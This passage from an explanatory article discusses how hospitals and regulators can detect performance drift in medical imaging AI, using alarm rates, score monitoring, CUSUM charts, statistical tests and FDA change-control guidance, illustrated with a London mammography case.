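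In the older data, the software had a sensitivity of 91.3% for cancers found at screening and a specificity of 94.1%. With those error rates, 6% to 8% of women would need to have cancer for the software to flag 11.3% to 12.3% of them, but only 0.8% did.

Kelly and colleagues suggest three causes for the shift: newer machines, a change in how people read mammograms, and a different mix of cases. The newer machines are the most convincing explanation for why the software flagged more women. In the older data, it flagged 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. A complete switch from the old model to the new one could have produced most of the rise. The comparison is not conclusive, because only 4,692 women had been examined on the newer model and they may have differed in other ways. But it fits the Swiss study, in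 which one threshold gave very different false-positive rates on different devices.

The human readers had become more specific, especially at service 2. This widened the gap between the software and the readers, and it made the target, which was tied to the first reader's rate, harder to meet. It can't have affected the software's scores, which depend only on the images.

The researchers describe a change in case mix, with cancer more common after they raised the thresholds than before. That would have slightly increased the number of alarms in the second period, so it can't explain the excess in the first. A larger share of first-time attenders would not explain it either, because the software flagged them only slightly more often than other women in the older data (7.1% against about 6.4%).

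### What hospitals can watch before they have diagnoses

The quickest signal is the alarm rate, the share of people the software flags. In London, the software typically finished reading a mammogram 18 minutes after it was taken, while the first human reading took about two days.

When disease is rare, most alarms come from healthy people, so the alarm rate depends mainly on the false-positive rate. For example, if a screening programme has a prevalence of 0.8% and its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 6%, the software flags about 67 of every 1,000 women, and about 60 of them are false positives.

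| Change | Women flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 67 |
| Prevalence doubles to 1.6% | 73 |
| Sensitivity halves to 45% | 63 |
| False-positive rate rises from 6% to 7% | 77 |
| False-positive rate doubles to 12% | 126 |

A large jump in alarms therefore almost always means more false positives. A steady alarm rate is much less informative, because the software could start missing half of all cancers and flag only four fewer women per 1,000. A rise of less than half a percentage point in the false-positive rate would offset that drop.

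Monitoring the scores can reveal a change sooner than monitoring the alarm rate, which doesn't reflect how far each score is from the threshold. If everyone's measurement rises by 0.36 standard deviations, as in the example above, comparing average scores would probably reveal the change after about 60 women, while the alarm rate would take about 170. However, a fault that affects only a few very high scores might hardly change the average.

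Hospitals can also track how often the software and human readers agree. When the software flags 12.3% of women and the reader flags 5.3%, they must disagree on at least 7% of the women. More disagreement can mean that the software has changed, or that the readers have, as in London. Once readers can see the software's results, they may start to follow them, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy.

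In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried all three kinds of monitoring on two commercial chest X-ray programs, using past images from two NHS trusts to simulate routine use. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

- To check the images, a neural network turned each X-ray into a list of features, and the platform looked for X-rays with unusual combinations. It found a small number, mostly with image-quality problems that staff could fix.
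- To check the output, the platform kept a running total for each finding, such as fluid around the lungs. The total moved when the software reported the finding more or less often than expected for patients of that age and sex. The researchers set limits that would give a false warning about 5% of the time, and few findings crossed them.
- To check agreement, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the software's results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other.

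The rise in agreement probably came from the readers, because the software did not change during the study and the researchers had assigned the X-rays at random. The readers may have grown more trusting of the software or more used to the task. Luis and colleagues suspect automation bias. The first two checks cover only one trust because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted the second trust's records.

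The running total, known as a CUSUM chart, was designed to detect a doubling of the odds that the software reports a finding. For software that normally flags 6.5% of women, doubling the odds would raise the rate to 12.2%, almost exactly what happened in London. Such a chart would probably have given a warning there after a few hundred women.

Hospitals can look at the test results of people they call back to check whether alarms were correct, which none of these signals shows directly. The results usually arrive within weeks, and hospitals can use them to tell a rise in disease from a rise in false positives.

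### How long does it take to detect a change?

The table below assumes a programme that screens 1,000 women a week, roughly the combined pace of the two London services, and finds eight cancers. Sensitivity starts at 90% and specificity at 94%, and earlier tests have measured both precisely. The numbers in the table give an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% chance of a false warning from a single check. Changes in specificity are inferred from the alarm rate, assuming that prevalence and sensitivity stay the same.

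| Change | People needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity falls to 88% | 170 women | less than 1 |
| Specificity falls to 92% | 1,300 women | 1–2 |
| Specificity falls to 93% | 5,200 women | 5 |
| Specificity falls to 93.5% | 20,000 women | 20 |
| Sensitivity falls to 70% | 24 women with cancer | 3 |
| Sensitivity falls to 80% | 86 women with cancer | 11 |
| Sensitivity falls to 85% | 316 women with cancer | 40 |

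A service that screens 400 women a week would need two and a half times as long. Estimating sensitivity takes even longer for rarer diseases. In the South Korean study of chest X-rays, about one person in 1,000 had lung cancer, so collecting 86 cases would take about 86,000 X-rays.

The times for sensitivity are also underestimates because they leave out the wait for a diagnosis. The London study followed women for three months, which is long enough to confirm most cancers found at screening. But in the older data, 56% of the cancers were found only later, at or before the next screening. A programme has to wait about three years to learn whether its software has become worse at finding those cancers.

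Testing women whom the software cleared would be faster but very inefficient, because at a sensitivity of 90%, only about one in 1,200 of them has cancer.

Frequent checks increase the risk of false warnings. If a programme ran an independent check every week, each with a 5% chance of a false warning, it would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Requiring stronger evidence at each check could reduce that yearly risk to 5%, but detecting a fall in specificity from 94% to 93% would then take about 11 weeks instead of 5. Real weekly swings, like those in London, would slow detection further.

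### A proposal for formal tests

Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 position paper by Pavel Dolin and colleagues. Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests whose error rates are known.

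Its proposal has two stages. The first tests whether the data have changed, either in the patients and images, in the share who are ill, or in the relationship between the two. If they have, the second stage uses confirmed diagnoses to test whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance, τ, chosen in advance:

- No action: old performance − new performance ≤ τ
- Action: old performance − new performance > τ

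A hospital can also test whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum. If there is a problem, the next step is to find out which patients it affects, because a stable average can hide a serious decline in a small group.

The paper uses accuracy as its example of a performance measure, but accuracy changes little when a test misses more cases of a rare disease. At a prevalence of 0.8%, halving sensitivity from 90% to 45% lowers accuracy by only 0.36 percentage points. A screening programme therefore needs to test sensitivity and specificity separately, with a tolerance for each.

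Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of diagnoses is a major unsolved problem. They suggest using a substitute that arrives sooner, such as a laboratory result or an earlier outcome. In screening, the obvious substitute is the radiologist's decision, but radiologists' decisions can drift too, as they did in London. Dolin and colleagues also suggest choosing which patients to follow up so that each diagnosis is as informative as possible. The weekly swings in London cast doubt on the tests' assumption that patients within each period are independent and come from a stable population.

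One alternative is to let the software keep learning from new patients. It could then adapt quickly, but it would need a constant supply of diagnoses, and regulators would find it harder to establish which version made a particular mistake.

### From detecting a change to finding its cause

A warning is useful only if the hospital knows how to respond. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method that separates changes in prevalence from changes in the images. They warn that correcting scores for prevalence when the images have changed can badly damage calibration. In London, such a correction could have attributed the extra alarms to cancer in 6% to 8% of women.

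Their method compares the images as well as the scores, which should help here. It correctly identified changes in equipment and image source 89% of the time on average, using 500 new images or 250 mammography examinations. It might still have given a partly wrong answer in London. If adjusting the old data to the estimated prevalence makes the old and new scores look alike, the method reports a change in prevalence, even if a new machine raised the scores.

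The researchers suggest running the method continuously on recent images. When nothing had changed, it gave a false warning about 5% of the time on most datasets, and somewhat more often on the mammography data, where the classes were very unequal. At 5%, a hospital running it weekly would investigate two or three false warnings a year.

Many real changes are harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested monitoring on two public chest X-ray models. In one experiment, they altered the models' internal features without changing any output. A monitor tracking the features gave a warning all six times, while one tracking the outputs never did.

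The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor gave a warning in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the Brier score worsened, while a measure based on the features was the best guide to losses in AUROC and in F1 at a fixed threshold. The most useful signal therefore depends on which aspect of performance declines, so hospitals have reason to monitor both the images and the model's outputs.

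These changes were artificial, and neither model had reached the AUROC of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues originally required. The experiments show that images can change without harming a detector, but they can't show how often real changes cause harm.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding, covers both the enriched studies that manufacturers run before sale and the changes they make afterwards. The 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas for doctors permits enriched test sets, but FDA warns that enrichment "will likely alter reader performance in the trial compared with clinical practice". Manufacturers may also add unusually difficult cases. FDA advises them not to select cases based on how the software performed on them, because doing so would directly distort the results.

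The FDA recommends including a measure based on the ROC curve in the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary measures. All of these suit enriched studies. The guidance's examples of summary measures include the call-back rate but not PPV. In an enriched study, the call-back rate would be higher than in practice because more patients are ill. A hospital still has to calculate the expected number of false alarms using its own prevalence.

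Manufacturers can use a predetermined change control plan for later changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. If FDA approves the plan along with the product, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally need a new application.

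In the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA allows plans to include different changes at different hospitals. The manufacturer should explain "what local factors or conditions warrant a local change". In one hypothetical example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator-setting software for particular sites and updates the label to tell users how the model "accounts for local experience and prevalence". Adjusting a threshold for a new mammography machine seems to fit this approach if the plan specifies when and how to do it.

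FDA also asks how manufacturers will make sure that improving sensitivity does not make specificity unacceptably worse, or the reverse. It asks whether they will monitor performance in real use, how they will respond to unexpected problems, and whether they can return to an earlier version. FDA largely leaves the numbers to the manufacturer. In an example about false alarms in intensive care, it gives the acceptable loss of sensitivity only as the placeholder "z%".

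RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research covering 2023 to 2025 in which most manufacturers of AI devices were not using optional predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

Reporting standards deal with published studies. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for prediction models, researchers who balanced their data should explain why and how, and describe any recalibration afterwards. All researchers should also report how they chose their thresholds. STARD-AI, published in 2025, adapts an earlier checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under the earlier version, researchers should report whether they chose the threshold in advance, how severe the disease was in participants who had it, and what other conditions the rest had. These details help readers judge whether a false-positive rate is likely to hold elsewhere. But neither checklist obliges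 a hospital to tell anyone when it changes a threshold during routine use.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that manufacturers in the European Union are responsible for monitoring medical devices after sale. The EU's AI Act will add monitoring duties for high-risk systems, including much medical software. Manufacturers can build alarm-rate checks into their products, but they need diagnoses from hospitals to tell which alarms were false.
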